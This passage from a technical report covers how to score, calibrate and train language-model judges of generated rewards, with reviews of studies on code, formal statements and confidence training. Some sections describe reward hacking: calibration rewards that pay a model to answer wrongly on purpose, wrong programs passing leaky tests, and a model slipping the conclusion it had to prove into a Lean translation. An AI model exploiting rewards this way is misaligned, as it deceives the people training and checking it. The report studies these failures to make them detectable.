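Adding a person who can settle doubtful cases changes the comparison again. With the losses used earlier (10 for a bad training run, 1 for discarding a good reward and 0.5 for asking), even a probability of 0.9 is too low to justify training without asking. People using the informative judge would refer eight rewards to the person and discard the two at 0.2, for a total loss of 4. With the constant judge, the total would be 5. The informative judge is better to use despite its worse log score, because the person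 catches the false approvals that the log score penalises heavily.

People who know how harmful each kind of error is should therefore calculate this loss directly. But it can't replace a strictly proper score, because it depends only on which side of a cut-off each probability falls. Changing the 0.9 to 0.7 would make the probabilities much better but leave the loss at 4, and that improvement could matter if the harm from each kind of error changed.

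If the consequences of errors are uncertain, the choice between the Brier and log scores depends on which errors matter most. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this choice a value judgement. Suppose a judge states 0.99 when the true probability is 0.95, or 0.54 when it is 0.5. Each error adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, but the log score penalizes the error near 1 about 13 times as heavily as the one near 0.5 (0.041 against 0.003).

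Ferrer and Ramos recommend the log score as a default, especially when mistakes have serious consequences, because a good Brier score can hide poor probabilities near 0 and 1. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who held the opposite view. He found it unacceptable that the log score gives an infinite penalty for a single event that was assigned probability zero and then happened.

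The log score suits generated rewards because it is sensitive to the difference between 0.95 and 0.99, which can determine whether anyone checks a reward before training. But a few confident mistakes can determine the result, so in a small set the ranking of judges may depend on one or two rewards. If one of those rewards is mislabelled, the log score will heavily penalise a judge that was right.

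### Putting rewards in order

Sometimes people only want to know which of sixteen candidate rewards to train on first. They then need a measure of how well the judge ranks rewards, such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

The judge approves every reward whose probability is at or above a cut-off. The ROC curve plots the share of matches approved against the share of mismatches approved as the cut-off falls. At a cut-off of 0.9, the judge approves 60% of the matches and 40% of the mismatches. At 0.6, it approves all of the matches and 60% of the mismatches. The area under the curve is 0.68.

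The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen match has a higher probability than a randomly chosen mismatch, counting a tie as half. The ten rewards make 25 pairs of a match and a mismatch. The match has the higher probability in 13 pairs, and 8 pairs are ties, so the area is (13 + 4) / 25 = 0.68. The constant judge gets 0.5, as does a random ordering on average.

How ties are counted matters because language models repeat the same few numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define the area as the chance that the correct case has a strictly higher score. Taken literally, this definition would give 13 / 25 = 0.52 here, and 0 for the constant judge.

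The area depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it does not measure calibration. Replacing 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 with 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would leave it at 0.68.

Studies of language-model judges often report a different area, the chance that a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one. For the same ten judgements, that area is 0.43. Seven of the ten verdicts are right, but two of the three wrong ones have the highest confidence. The judge's probabilities are useful for ranking the rewards, but its confidence is worse than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. A report should state which area it gives.

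### Skill and the base rate

A Brier score of 0.09 sounds much better than 0.241. But if 90% of the rewards in a set are matches, a judge that always states 0.9 will get 0.09 without looking at any of them. A skill score allows for this by comparing the judge with a constant judge that always states the base rate:

skill = 1 − (judge's score) / (constant judge's score)

A perfect judge has a skill of 1, and a judge that scores the same as the constant judge has a skill of 0. The informative judge has a skill of 1 − 0.241 / 0.25, or about 0.04, on the Brier score and about −0.05 on the log score. The judge that always states 0.9 has a skill of 0, despite its Brier score of 0.09.

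Ferrer and Ramos report the ratio itself, without subtracting it from 1. If the ratio is above 1, it is better to use the base rate or recalibrate the judge. They note that a well-calibrated system never has a ratio above 1, so the informative judge's ratio of 1.05 on the log score points to poor calibration.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when they use a proper score. The outcomes a judge predicts also determine the constant judge's score, so a judge can sometimes get a slightly better expected skill by stating something other than the true probability. For the Brier score, this advantage disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows. Ranking judges by their average scores on the same rewards is safer, and skill can then be used to show how much they improve on the base rate.

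Skill isn't fully comparable across sets either, because the faults in one set can be harder to spot than those in another with the same base rate.

### How many rewards are enough

If a judge states 0.9 for 50 independent rewards and is perfectly calibrated, the share that match has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.04

With 50 rewards given a probability of 0.9, the share that match the task's intent could easily be anywhere from about 82% to 98%. That is too few rewards to tell whether the 0.9 should be 0.95, above which training without asking becomes the best choice under the losses used earlier. Reducing the standard error to 0.025, half the difference between 0.9 and 0.95, would take 144 rewards at 0.9 alone.

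Ten judgements are too few to support firm conclusions. If a perfectly calibrated judge gave five rewards a probability of 0.9 each, three or fewer would match about 8% of the time, so the apparent overconfidence could be due to chance. The informative judge's Brier score is better than the constant judge's by 0.009, with a standard error of about 0.10. If the same pattern continued, this difference would reach two standard errors after about 5,000 independent rewards.

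Clustering by task increases the standard error. If the 50 rewards at 0.9 were clustered as strongly as the 800 rewards from 50 tasks in the earlier example, the standard error would be about 0.12, which is too large to confidently distinguish 0.9 from 0.7.

Lane describes bootstrapping, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in any of these measures. Researchers create many new sets of the same size by drawing cases at random from the original, so that some cases appear more than once and others not at all. They then look at how much the measure varies. For generated rewards, they should draw whole tasks:

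1. From a set of 100 tasks, draw 100 tasks at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Include every reward for each task drawn, and include them twice if the task comes up twice.
3. Recalculate the Brier score, the log score and the other measures.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

To compare two judges, researchers should calculate the difference between their scores on each resampled set of tasks. Both judges are then scored on the same easy and hard tasks, which usually makes the interval for the difference narrower than their separate intervals would suggest. If the original set has only a handful of tasks, the interval tends to be too narrow, because a few tasks can't show how much tasks vary.

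Bootstrapping doesn't remove the bias in ECE. To see how large the bias is, researchers can keep the judge's probabilities and replace the real outcomes with random ones, making each reward a match with exactly its stated probability. The ECE of these artificial sets shows what a perfectly calibrated judge would get. The figure of 0.18 for the ten judgements comes from the exact version of this calculation. (Lane describes a related method, consistency resampling, which draws the outcomes from an estimate of the true frequencies.)

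### What to report together

The main result should be one strictly proper score, chosen before anyone sees the results and based on how serious different errors would be. The log score is better if people will train on highly rated rewards without checking them, provided that the set is large enough that one or two mistakes won't decide the outcome. Otherwise, the Brier score is better because it is easier to split into components and less sensitive to a single bad label. Reporting both is easy, and if they rank the judges differently, readers will know that the better judge depends on which errors matter most to them. The report should also include the score of a constant judge, which gives every reward the same probability, because a score such as 0.241 is hard to interpret without that comparison.

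Reliability and resolution should come next because problems with them need different fixes. ROC area is worth adding if people will use the judge to choose among candidates. If the harm from each type of error is known, the actual loss based on it is probably the most useful number for the people running the training.

Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend a reliability diagram to show calibration, a ROC curve to show ordering, and a Murphy diagram to show the average loss at every cut-off. For the ten judgements, the two judges' curves on a Murphy diagram would cross at 0.6, and readers could see which judge has the lower average loss at their own cut-off.

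ECE is useful mainly for comparison with earlier studies, most of which report it. Anyone reporting ECE should describe the bins, say whether it measures the probability of a match or confidence in a verdict, and give the value that a perfectly calibrated judge would get on the same number of rewards. Silva Filho and colleagues advise always pairing ECE with a proper score.

A report should give all of these figures alongside the base rate, the number of rewards and tasks, the number of missing answers, and intervals computed by resampling tasks. The figures are also defined for rewards that each have one correct label, so a set with split votes or doubtful labels needs different treatment.

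Researchers can also publish the list of probabilities, labels and tasks. The list takes up little space, and anyone who weighs the errors differently could use it to calculate the loss that matters to them.

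## What tests of language-model judges have found

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of judges' probabilities for generated rewards. In the closest studies, judges assess something similar, such as a program that a test suite rewarded, or code alongside its written requirements. Most of these studies collected only verdicts or grades, so they measure accuracy and not calibration. Their published counts sometimes show how often a verdict was right, and therefore what probability a judge should have given it.

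### Programs that the tests had rewarded

Part of the skill of reviewing a test suite is spotting wrong programs that pass it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the study of short Python problems from MBPP, includes an exploratory test of this skill. The judges read programs that had passed the original tests and, without running them, estimated each one's probability of passing. The study scored only how well these probabilities ranked right programs above wrong ones, using the area under the ROC curve.

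The judges did well on programs written by the small models the study had trained. The area under the curve was about 0.96 for GPT-5.6, 0.89 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.79 for MiMo-v2.5-Pro.

DeepSeek and MiMo did much worse on their own programs. Each model wrote four programs for each of 378 problems. Of the 1,442 DeepSeek programs that passed the original tests, 217 failed the extra tests, as did 175 of MiMo's 1,285. DeepSeek scored 0.617 at telling its wrong programs from its right ones, and MiMo scored 0.639. Ranking nearly the same programs by length alone scored higher, at 0.655 for DeepSeek's programs and 0.674 for MiMo's.

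This could mean that models miss their own mistakes, but it could also mean that strong models make subtler mistakes than small ones. To separate these explanations, the study had each model judge the other's programs. MiMo scored 0.592 on DeepSeek's programs and DeepSeek scored 0.591 on MiMo's, each slightly worse than the model that had written them. The preplanned comparison, on DeepSeek's programs, gave a difference of −0.025, with a 95% interval from −0.090 to 0.040. The paper calls this unresolved, because a model could be bad at spotting its own errors but make up for it by being a better judge overall. The four similar scores do suggest that both judges found these errors hard to spot, whichever model had made them. GPT-5.6 did better, with 0.756 and 0.744, though only in a single session, and it had previously reviewed the study's code.

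In another experiment, the judge was told that a program was its own work or another model's. This made DeepSeek relatively harsher on wrong programs it had actually written and relatively more lenient on MiMo's. MiMo showed no detectable change. The results don't show whether DeepSeek responded to something familiar in its own code or whether the two sets of programs differed in other ways.

The study reports no calibration figures, but its counts allow a rough check. If a judge is calibrated, fewer than half of the programs it rates below 0.5 should be correct. DeepSeek rated 239 of its own programs below 0.5, and 175 of them (73%) passed the extra tests. For MiMo, the figure was 37 of 54 (69%). Both judges rated these programs far too low. The base rate is probably part of the reason. Every program in the set had already passed the original tests, so about 85% were correct, and a judge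 without this information can't adjust for it.

The judges also missed most of the errors, giving a probability of 0.5 or more to 71% of DeepSeek's wrong programs and 90% of MiMo's. These figures may understate how well the judges did, because the extra tests often rejected correct code written by the small models and may have rejected some correct programs here too.

Most of the wrong programs (85% for DeepSeek and 78% for MiMo) came from problems where the same model had no right program in the set. The judges may therefore have recognised problems with weak tests rather than individual bugs. That ability would be less useful for reviewing code than for judging rewards, where the task is to assess the tests. According to the paper, its results cover two models on one benchmark and support no conclusion about frontier models in general.

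### Code against written requirements

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five judges a written requirement and a Python function and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the function met the requirement. They used more than 700 tasks from three benchmarks, and each task had a correct function and a buggy one. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the results describe older models. The study measured only the accuracy of the verdicts.

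Jin and Chen also varied how much the prompt asked for. These are GPT-4o's error rates on MBPP:

| What the prompt asks for | Correct code rejected | Buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| Verdict and explanation | 74.1% | 0% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 87.9% | About 0% |

In a set with equal numbers of correct and buggy functions, 27% of the functions that GPT-4o rejected under the shortest prompt would be correct. Under the longest prompt, about 47% would be correct, so a rejection would be almost no evidence of a bug. Acceptances would be more reliable under the longest prompt, but GPT-4o would rarely accept a function.

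Asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections for every model on every benchmark, compared with asking for a verdict alone. Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects. On MBPP, it lowered Mistral Small's false rejection rate from 60.9% to 47.8% but raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 74.7% to 91.9%. Results also varied between runs. With the longest prompt, Claude rejected 36% of the correct HumanEval functions in one experiment and 46% in another.

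These results are a reason to be cautious about the prompt suggested earlier for Reward B, which asks the judge to describe likely failures before giving any numbers. Researchers should compare it with a version that asks only for the numbers.

Among 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, 48% claimed that the logic was wrong, often without an example to support the claim. Another 14% invented a requirement. For generated rewards, an invented requirement isn't always an error. People who say "clear the table" expect the cups to stay intact without saying so, and a judge that adds this condition has understood the request. If the judge also requires the arm to return to its starting position, it has probably misunderstood. Jin and Chen's labels can't distinguish these cases, and Jin and Chen acknowledge that a "correct" function may follow only one of several reasonable readings of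 its requirement.

The judges' explanations are an unreliable guide to repairing the code. When the judges correctly rejected buggy code, they described the symptom correctly in at least 91% of cases for every model and benchmark, but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75%. When GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, in most cases the model rejected code that the explanation had described as fine.

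Jin and Chen reduced the false rejections by running both the original function and the judge's proposed fix. If the two behaved the same on the tests, or if only the original passed, they changed the verdict to "yes". The average false-rejection rate on MBPP fell from 69.0% to 28.9%, with little increase in false approvals. But the method relies on the benchmark's trusted tests, which a newly generated reward doesn't have.

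### Formal statements and their originals

Judging whether a Lean statement means the same as a mathematician's sentence is similar to judging whether a reward matches a request, although mathematical writing leaves less unsaid. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade Lean translations of textbook statements from 0 to 10. They accepted a translation if it compiled and both judges gave it at least 9.

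This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by Aristotle, a system that neither judge's developer had built. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases, so the judges had limited room to do better. The judges erred mainly by being too strict. The reviewers confirmed 44 of 46 acceptances but only 10 of 13 rejections. The rule had also rejected 67 compiling translations by a GPT-5.2 agent, and the reviewers checked all 67 and found 13 faithful.

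Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on three labelled sets: formulas from a handbook of mathematical functions, a version of Zhang and colleagues' data, and the undergraduate problems of ProofNet. Their main measure is the share of accepted statements that are wrong. Their counts also give the share of wrong statements that each judge missed:

| Set | Wrong statements in the set | GPT-5.5: errors missed | GPT-5.5: accepted but wrong | Opus 4.6: errors missed | Opus 4.6: accepted but wrong |
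|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function formulas | 61% | 9.7% | 15.7% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| *Beyond Compilation* | 30% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 22.6% | 9.2% |
| ProofNet | 56% | 12.7% | 14.8% | 21.6% | 21.4% |

Each judge missed a similar share of the errors in all three sets, but its approvals were much more reliable in sets with fewer errors. A "yes" from GPT-5.5 had a probability of about 0.84 of being correct on the function formulas and 0.96 on the *Beyond Compilation* set. With the losses used earlier, a person would need to review a "yes" on the function formulas but not on the *Beyond Compilation* set.

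The base rate has the opposite effect on rejections. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled, and a review found real translation errors in only 4 of them. The reviewers were other language models, including Opus 5.5, and on earlier cases they had missed about one in six of the errors that people found. Even so, most of the rejections were probably mistaken or came from defects in the original statements.

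The paper gives a formula that explains how this can happen without any change in the judge. If a share e of the translations are wrong, and the judge accepts a share m of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the faithful ones, the share of its rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If a judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are correct when 1% are wrong. As models get better at writing rewards, a smaller share of a judge's rejections will be correct unless the judge improves too.

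Both judges also missed more errors on all three sets when Mei and Douglas gave them 16 statements in one prompt. Opus 4.6's miss rate on the *Beyond Compilation* set rose from 23% to 40%. The same could happen if a judge were given all 16 candidates from a round of Eureka's search in one prompt.

### Errors that judges miss

Some errors that judges missed depend on a technical convention. One textbook statement says that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions as translated into Lean but doesn't contain the identity. Gemini still gave the translation 10 out of 10, as did one of the human reviewers. A generated reward could contain a similar error if, for example, a simulator returned a distance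 of 0 for an object it couldn't find, so that losing the object counted as reaching it.

Judges also missed errors that make a statement vacuously true. In a formula about the zeros of a function, the handbook orders the zeros by absolute value, but the translation ordered them by real part. No such ordering exists, so the translation's assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion followed from them. Every judge that Mei and Douglas tested accepted the translation. Only a mechanical check found the problem, by showing that the proof still worked with a different conclusion.

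Judges can also miss a clear change of meaning. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 translated logic problems into Lean. In one problem, it changed "a design by Max" to a design that Max adores. Another problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and DeepSeek-R1 replaced this with the claim it was supposed to prove, that the country won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, missed both errors.

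Reference labels contain errors of this kind too. Mei and Douglas had an expert review the statements that their checks flagged, and they found 18 mistranslations among the *Beyond Compilation* statements labelled correct. Another 43 were faithful translations of defective originals. A judge that calls one of these 43 a match is right about the translation. In the same way, a judge can correctly say that a reward captures a request, even if the person would regret making that request.

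### Finished tasks

Other judges assess what an agent has done. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, a coding agent wrote a verifier that reads the relevant facts from files, databases and other internal records. These verifiers agreed with human reviewers more closely than a language-model judge did, especially when success depended on details that screenshots don't show.

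This comparison measures accuracy, and its results partly reflect how much the judge could see. A judge that reviews a reward before training is less limited because it can read all of the code, but one that watches videos of a trained robot might miss details the video doesn't show, such as whether a cup has cracked.

### Confidence in verdicts

The best calibration measurements are for judges that choose the better of two responses. Radharapu and colleagues found on JudgeBench that the confidence these judges state tends to be too high.

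The counts from the MBPP study fit this pattern. When DeepSeek gave a program a probability below 0.5 of being correct, it was in effect judging the program wrong with more than 50% confidence, but only 27% of those programs were wrong. An overconfident judge can therefore give probabilities that are too low for the rewards it rejects, as well as too high for the ones it approves.

Grades may not provide much more information than verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues varied the pass mark from 7 to 10, the result changed for only about 30 of the agent's 198 translations that compiled. Most translations received either a very high grade from both judges or a clearly low one from at least one of them.

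### Too strict or too lenient

The studies found that a judge's error rates depend heavily on the task and the prompt. Some judges mostly reject correct programs while others mostly accept wrong ones, even on the same MBPP problems. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o for a verdict alone, it rejected 36% of the correct programs and accepted 4% of the buggy ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, MiMo rated only 3% of its correct programs below 0.5 but rated 90% of its wrong ones at 0.5 or higher.

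The models and prompts differed, but the choice of bugs probably explains much of the conflict. Jin and Chen used planted bugs, most of which ordinary tests would presumably catch. MiMo's wrong programs had all passed the original tests, so the obvious errors were already gone, and a judge will look more lenient without them.

Judges of generated rewards will often get the harder kind of set, because automatic checks may first remove rewards that crash or never give any points. The remaining mismatches will look more like Reward A.

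Error rates also differ between models. On the ProofNet statements, Opus 4.6 rejected 0.6% of the correct translations and accepted 22% of the wrong ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected 8% and accepted 13%. Which model would be better for reviewing rewards depends on how harmful a false approval is compared with a false rejection, and both might behave differently with another prompt.

### Misreadings that author and judge share

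The language model that judges a reward has usually learned from much of the same text as the model that wrote it, and the two may be the same model. Requests leave out details, and both models are likely to fill the gaps in the same way, so the judge may approve a reward because it interpreted the request as the writing model did.

Such shared misreadings can make an otherwise good judge's approvals much less reliable. Suppose that 80 of 100 rewards are matches, 10 contain a coding slip and 10 come from a misreading. The judge approves 90% of the matches and catches 90% of the slips. If it also catches 90% of the misreadings, it approves 72 matches and 2 mismatches, so 97% of the approved rewards are matches. If it shares most of the misreadings and catches only 30% of them, it approves 8 mismatches, and the figure falls to 90%. Under the earlier losses, training without asking a person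 is the best choice at 97% but not at 90%.

There is little evidence that a judge is especially bad at seeing its own model's errors. When DeepSeek and MiMo swapped programs, neither judged the other's programs better than the model that wrote them. Results on formal statements also suggest this. GPT-5.2 was both the model behind the translation agent and the stricter of the two judges, and an expert confirmed 67 of 70 of the agent's accepted translations (96%), the same share that reviewers confirmed for Aristotle. Applied to all 131 of the agent's accepted translations, the expert's findings imply that the judges missed about 6 errors, compared with the 54 they caught. Aristotle's compiling translations contained only 6 errors, of which the judges missed 2, so this comparison can't rule out a moderate difference.

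The evidence that different models miss the same errors is stronger. Claude missed changes of meaning that DeepSeek-R1 had made, and judges from two companies accepted the contradictory statement about zeros. As with the panels of judges described earlier, approval from another company's model isn't independent evidence.

*OpenComputer* uses disagreements between a language model and a verifier to find errors in the verifier. An agent attempts about 15 practice tasks in each application, and the model and the verifier both assess the results. If they disagree and the verifier is at fault, the system repairs the verifier. If both make the same mistake, the system misses it. The faulty verifiers in VerifierBench that had passed their authors' own trial solutions went unnoticed in a similar way.

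None of these studies tests the shared error that matters most for rewards, which is misreading what a person left unsaid. Their tasks came with written requirements or precise originals, so most of the errors concerned code or mathematics. In a direct test, several models would write rewards for short, everyday requests, and every model would judge every reward. The people who made the requests would label each mismatch as a coding slip or a misreading. If judges approved misreadings mainly in rewards written by their own model, changing the judge would help. If they approved the same misreadings regardless of which model wrote the reward, someone would have to ask the people who made the requests what they meant.

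## Correcting the probabilities and acting on them

A judge that is too strict or too lenient can still be useful if its errors are consistent. If 60% of the rewards to which it gives a probability of 0.9 turn out to match the task's intent, people can read its 0.9 as 0.6. Recalibration applies this kind of correction to every probability, using a map from stated to corrected probabilities that researchers fit on labelled rewards. This leaves the judge unchanged, but researchers can also train it to state more accurate probabilities. Either way, someone still has to decide which rewards to train on, which to discard and which to show to a person.

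### Fitting a correction

Temperature scaling, the simplest method, works on the logarithm of the odds. For a stated probability s, let z = ln(s / (1 − s)). The corrected probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−z / t))

and researchers choose the temperature t that gives the best log score on labelled rewards. With t = 2, the odds become their square root, so 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), and 0.2 becomes 0.33. Temperatures above 1 move every probability towards 0.5, which suits an overconfident judge. But 0.5 always stays at 0.5 and no probability can cross it, so temperature scaling can't help if only 40% of the rewards at 0.6 are matches. An answer of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to limit the range first.

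Platt scaling fits two numbers, w and b:

1 / (1 + exp(−(wz + b)))

Here w replaces 1/t, and b multiplies all the odds by the same factor. With w = 1 and b = −1.39, the odds fall to a quarter of their original value, so a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.5. Platt designed the method for classifiers whose scores have no upper or lower limit. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that it works less well on raw probabilities, where it can't fix overconfidence and will distort the probabilities of a judge that is already well calibrated. Using z instead of s avoids the distortion, because w = 1 and b = 0 then leave every probability unchanged. Silva Filho and colleagues also describe beta calibration, which adds a third number so the correction can differ between high and low probabilities. That might suit a judge that is overconfident only when it approves.

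Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never mean a lower chance of a match:

1. Sort the labelled rewards by stated probability, and put rewards with the same probability in one group.
2. Calculate the share of matches in each group.
3. If a group has a lower share than the group below it, merge the two and recalculate.
4. Repeat until the shares never fall, then use each group's share as its corrected probability.

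The resulting map has the lowest Brier score on the labelled rewards of any map that never decreases. It can fit shapes that the two formulas can't, but it also fits noise. In the ten-judgement example, it would turn 0.2 into 0 based on two rewards, so researchers usually keep its output slightly away from 0 and 1.

Isotonic regression needs the most labels, because it estimates the match rate at each level of judge confidence from one group of rewards. Estimating a match rate near 0.9 with a standard error of 0.025 takes 144 independent rewards at that level alone. Temperature scaling uses every labelled reward to estimate one number, so a few hundred in total may be enough. With a small labelled set, the choice is probably between temperature and Platt scaling, and Platt scaling is safer if the judge is too generous or too harsh across the whole range.

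### What a correction can't add

All three methods take a single number as input, so if the judge gives 0.8 to both Reward A and Reward B, their corrected probabilities will also be equal. Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive w, keep the rewards in the same order, so the area under the ROC curve doesn't change. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change the area slightly.

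Recalibration can turn a misleading judge into one that is calibrated but uninformative. If a judge gives every reward a 0.9 probability of matching the task intent, and half of the rewards match, recalibration only changes every 0.9 to 0.5.

A correction can improve the ordering if it uses more information than the judge's score. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, corrected a judge's scores for chatbot responses using the length of each response as well as the score, because judges tend to favour long responses. This improved the ranking of the chatbots. For generated rewards, the extra inputs might be the model that wrote the reward, the type of task and the length of the code, though each added input requires more labels.

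### Training a model to state better probabilities

Reinforcement learning for question answering usually gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

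reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer at 0.9 earns −0.81.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The model's expected score is highest when it states q = p, which makes that score p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

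This second property depends on the choice of score. A model can always get a reward of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Under RLCR, an honest attempt has an expected reward of p², which is never lower. If a log penalty replaces the Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 that is −0.19, so the model would do better by giving the deliberately wrong answer.

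Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let λ be the bonus for a right answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for stating p when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The expected reward for an honest answer has slope λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0), so better answers never earn less as long as

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, the left side is ln((1 − p) / p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no bonus is large enough.

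They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. With the ordinary reward, 63.0% of its answers were right and its ECE was 0.37. With RLCR, 62.1% were right and the ECE was 0.03. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the training reward, because asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence lowered the ECE only to 0.34.

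The improvement was smaller across six unfamiliar datasets, where the ECE was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.40 before any training. The improvement was also smaller for the newer Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 with the ordinary reward and 0.23 with RLCR.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the log score and avoided the nonsense problem in another way. Their model answers first, and training then treats that answer as fixed and rewards only the confidence. They clip the confidence to a range just inside 0 and 1. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this training cut the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.346 to 0.023 and left its accuracy at 63%. A probe on the model's activations had a slightly lower ECE, 0.019, but separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

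Transfer was uneven here too. On medical exam questions, the trained model's ECE was 0.115, compared with 0.448 for the original model. On common-sense questions, its ECE was 0.293, no better than the original's 0.282, although its confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the original's did.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (July 2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards of this kind a model can exploit by answering wrongly on purpose. A safe reward must use a proper score and give at least as much for a right answer as for a wrong one when the confidence is close to 0. RLCR gives 0 for both, which meets this condition. Doubling the Brier penalty makes the reward unsafe, because a right answer then gets −1 while a wrong one still gets 0.

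They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed. The table gives the share of questions it answered correctly after training:

| Training reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| With double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| With log penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% |

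The unsafe rewards did proportionally more damage on the hard questions, where an honest attempt earns the least reward. The effect doesn't always appear, and the double Brier penalty did almost no harm on one set of maths problems. Damani and colleagues found that the log penalty failed completely in an artificial prediction task but only slightly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues found that accuracy held up when they cut the log penalty to about a fifth of its size.

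### From answering questions to judging rewards

All of these models rated their own answers. A judge of generated rewards rates something that another model has already written, so it can't improve its score by making the reward worse. If it states only the probability of a match, researchers can train it on the Brier score or a clipped log score without a bonus for being right. *Rewarding Doubt* is the closest existing method because it fixes the answer before training the confidence.

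Two variations would bring the problem back. If the judge gives a verdict and then its confidence in that verdict, it can call an obvious mismatch a match, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect calibration score. If the same model writes the reward and rates it, training on calibration alone would favour writing worthless rewards and rating them 0. Both cases need a bonus for being right and a penalty that meets the condition above.

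The harder problem is getting labels. A program can mark 20,000 trivia answers by comparing text, but labelling a generated reward takes a set of test solutions, a training run or a person. VerifierBench covers only 222 tasks. Mistakes in the labels matter too, and Tan and colleagues warn that marking errors may find their way into the model's confidence. If the labels came from official verifiers that are too lenient, the judge would learn to give high probabilities to lenient rewards. (Rewards on which reviewers split have no single outcome to train on, so they need a different target.)

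With a few hundred labelled rewards, recalibration is the realistic choice. Training the judge is worth considering with many thousands, or if its probabilities hardly separate rewards that match the task intent from those that don't, since training can also improve how it ranks rewards.

### When the tasks or the authors change

A correction is fitted to particular rewards, and it can fail on others. The easiest change to handle is a new base rate. If the judge still treats matches and mismatches as it did before, the new odds are

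corrected odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

In the earlier example, where the share of matches falls from a half to a fifth, the odds for a probability of 0.8 fall from 4 to 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5, as before. The judges of formal statements nearly met this requirement, since each missed a similar share of the errors in all three sets.

The formula fails if the mix of mistakes in the generated rewards changes. For example, a newer model might stop writing rewards that crash but still misread requests. A judge that catches crashes more easily than misreadings will then miss a larger share of the mismatches. Measuring this effect requires new labels.

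Landesberg and Narayan propose a small audit for each new source. They had five versions of a chatbot respond to 4,961 prompts, and a cheap judge scored every response. They fitted a correction on trusted scores for one version. For each of the others, they tested whether the average difference between the trusted and corrected scores was zero. They recommend about 50 to 200 trusted labels per source. If a source fails the audit, they recommend fitting a new correction or no longer reporting absolute values for it.

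The correction passed the audit for a copy of the original chatbot, a larger model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a version that gave deliberately unhelpful responses, where the corrected scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The trusted scores came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the audit can detect when a cheap judge stops tracking a better one, but not that it can detect when a judge stops tracking human judgements. The unhelpful chatbot was also an extreme case.

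For generated rewards, each new author model or family of tasks would need its own audit. Suppose people label 100 rewards by a new author model, one per task, all with corrected probabilities of about 0.8, and 65 are matches. The match rate is then 0.15 lower than predicted. If the correction still held, the standard error of that difference would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so the correction clearly fails. Smaller changes are harder to detect. Even with 200 labels, the audit would miss a drop in the match rate from 80% to 75% more often than not.

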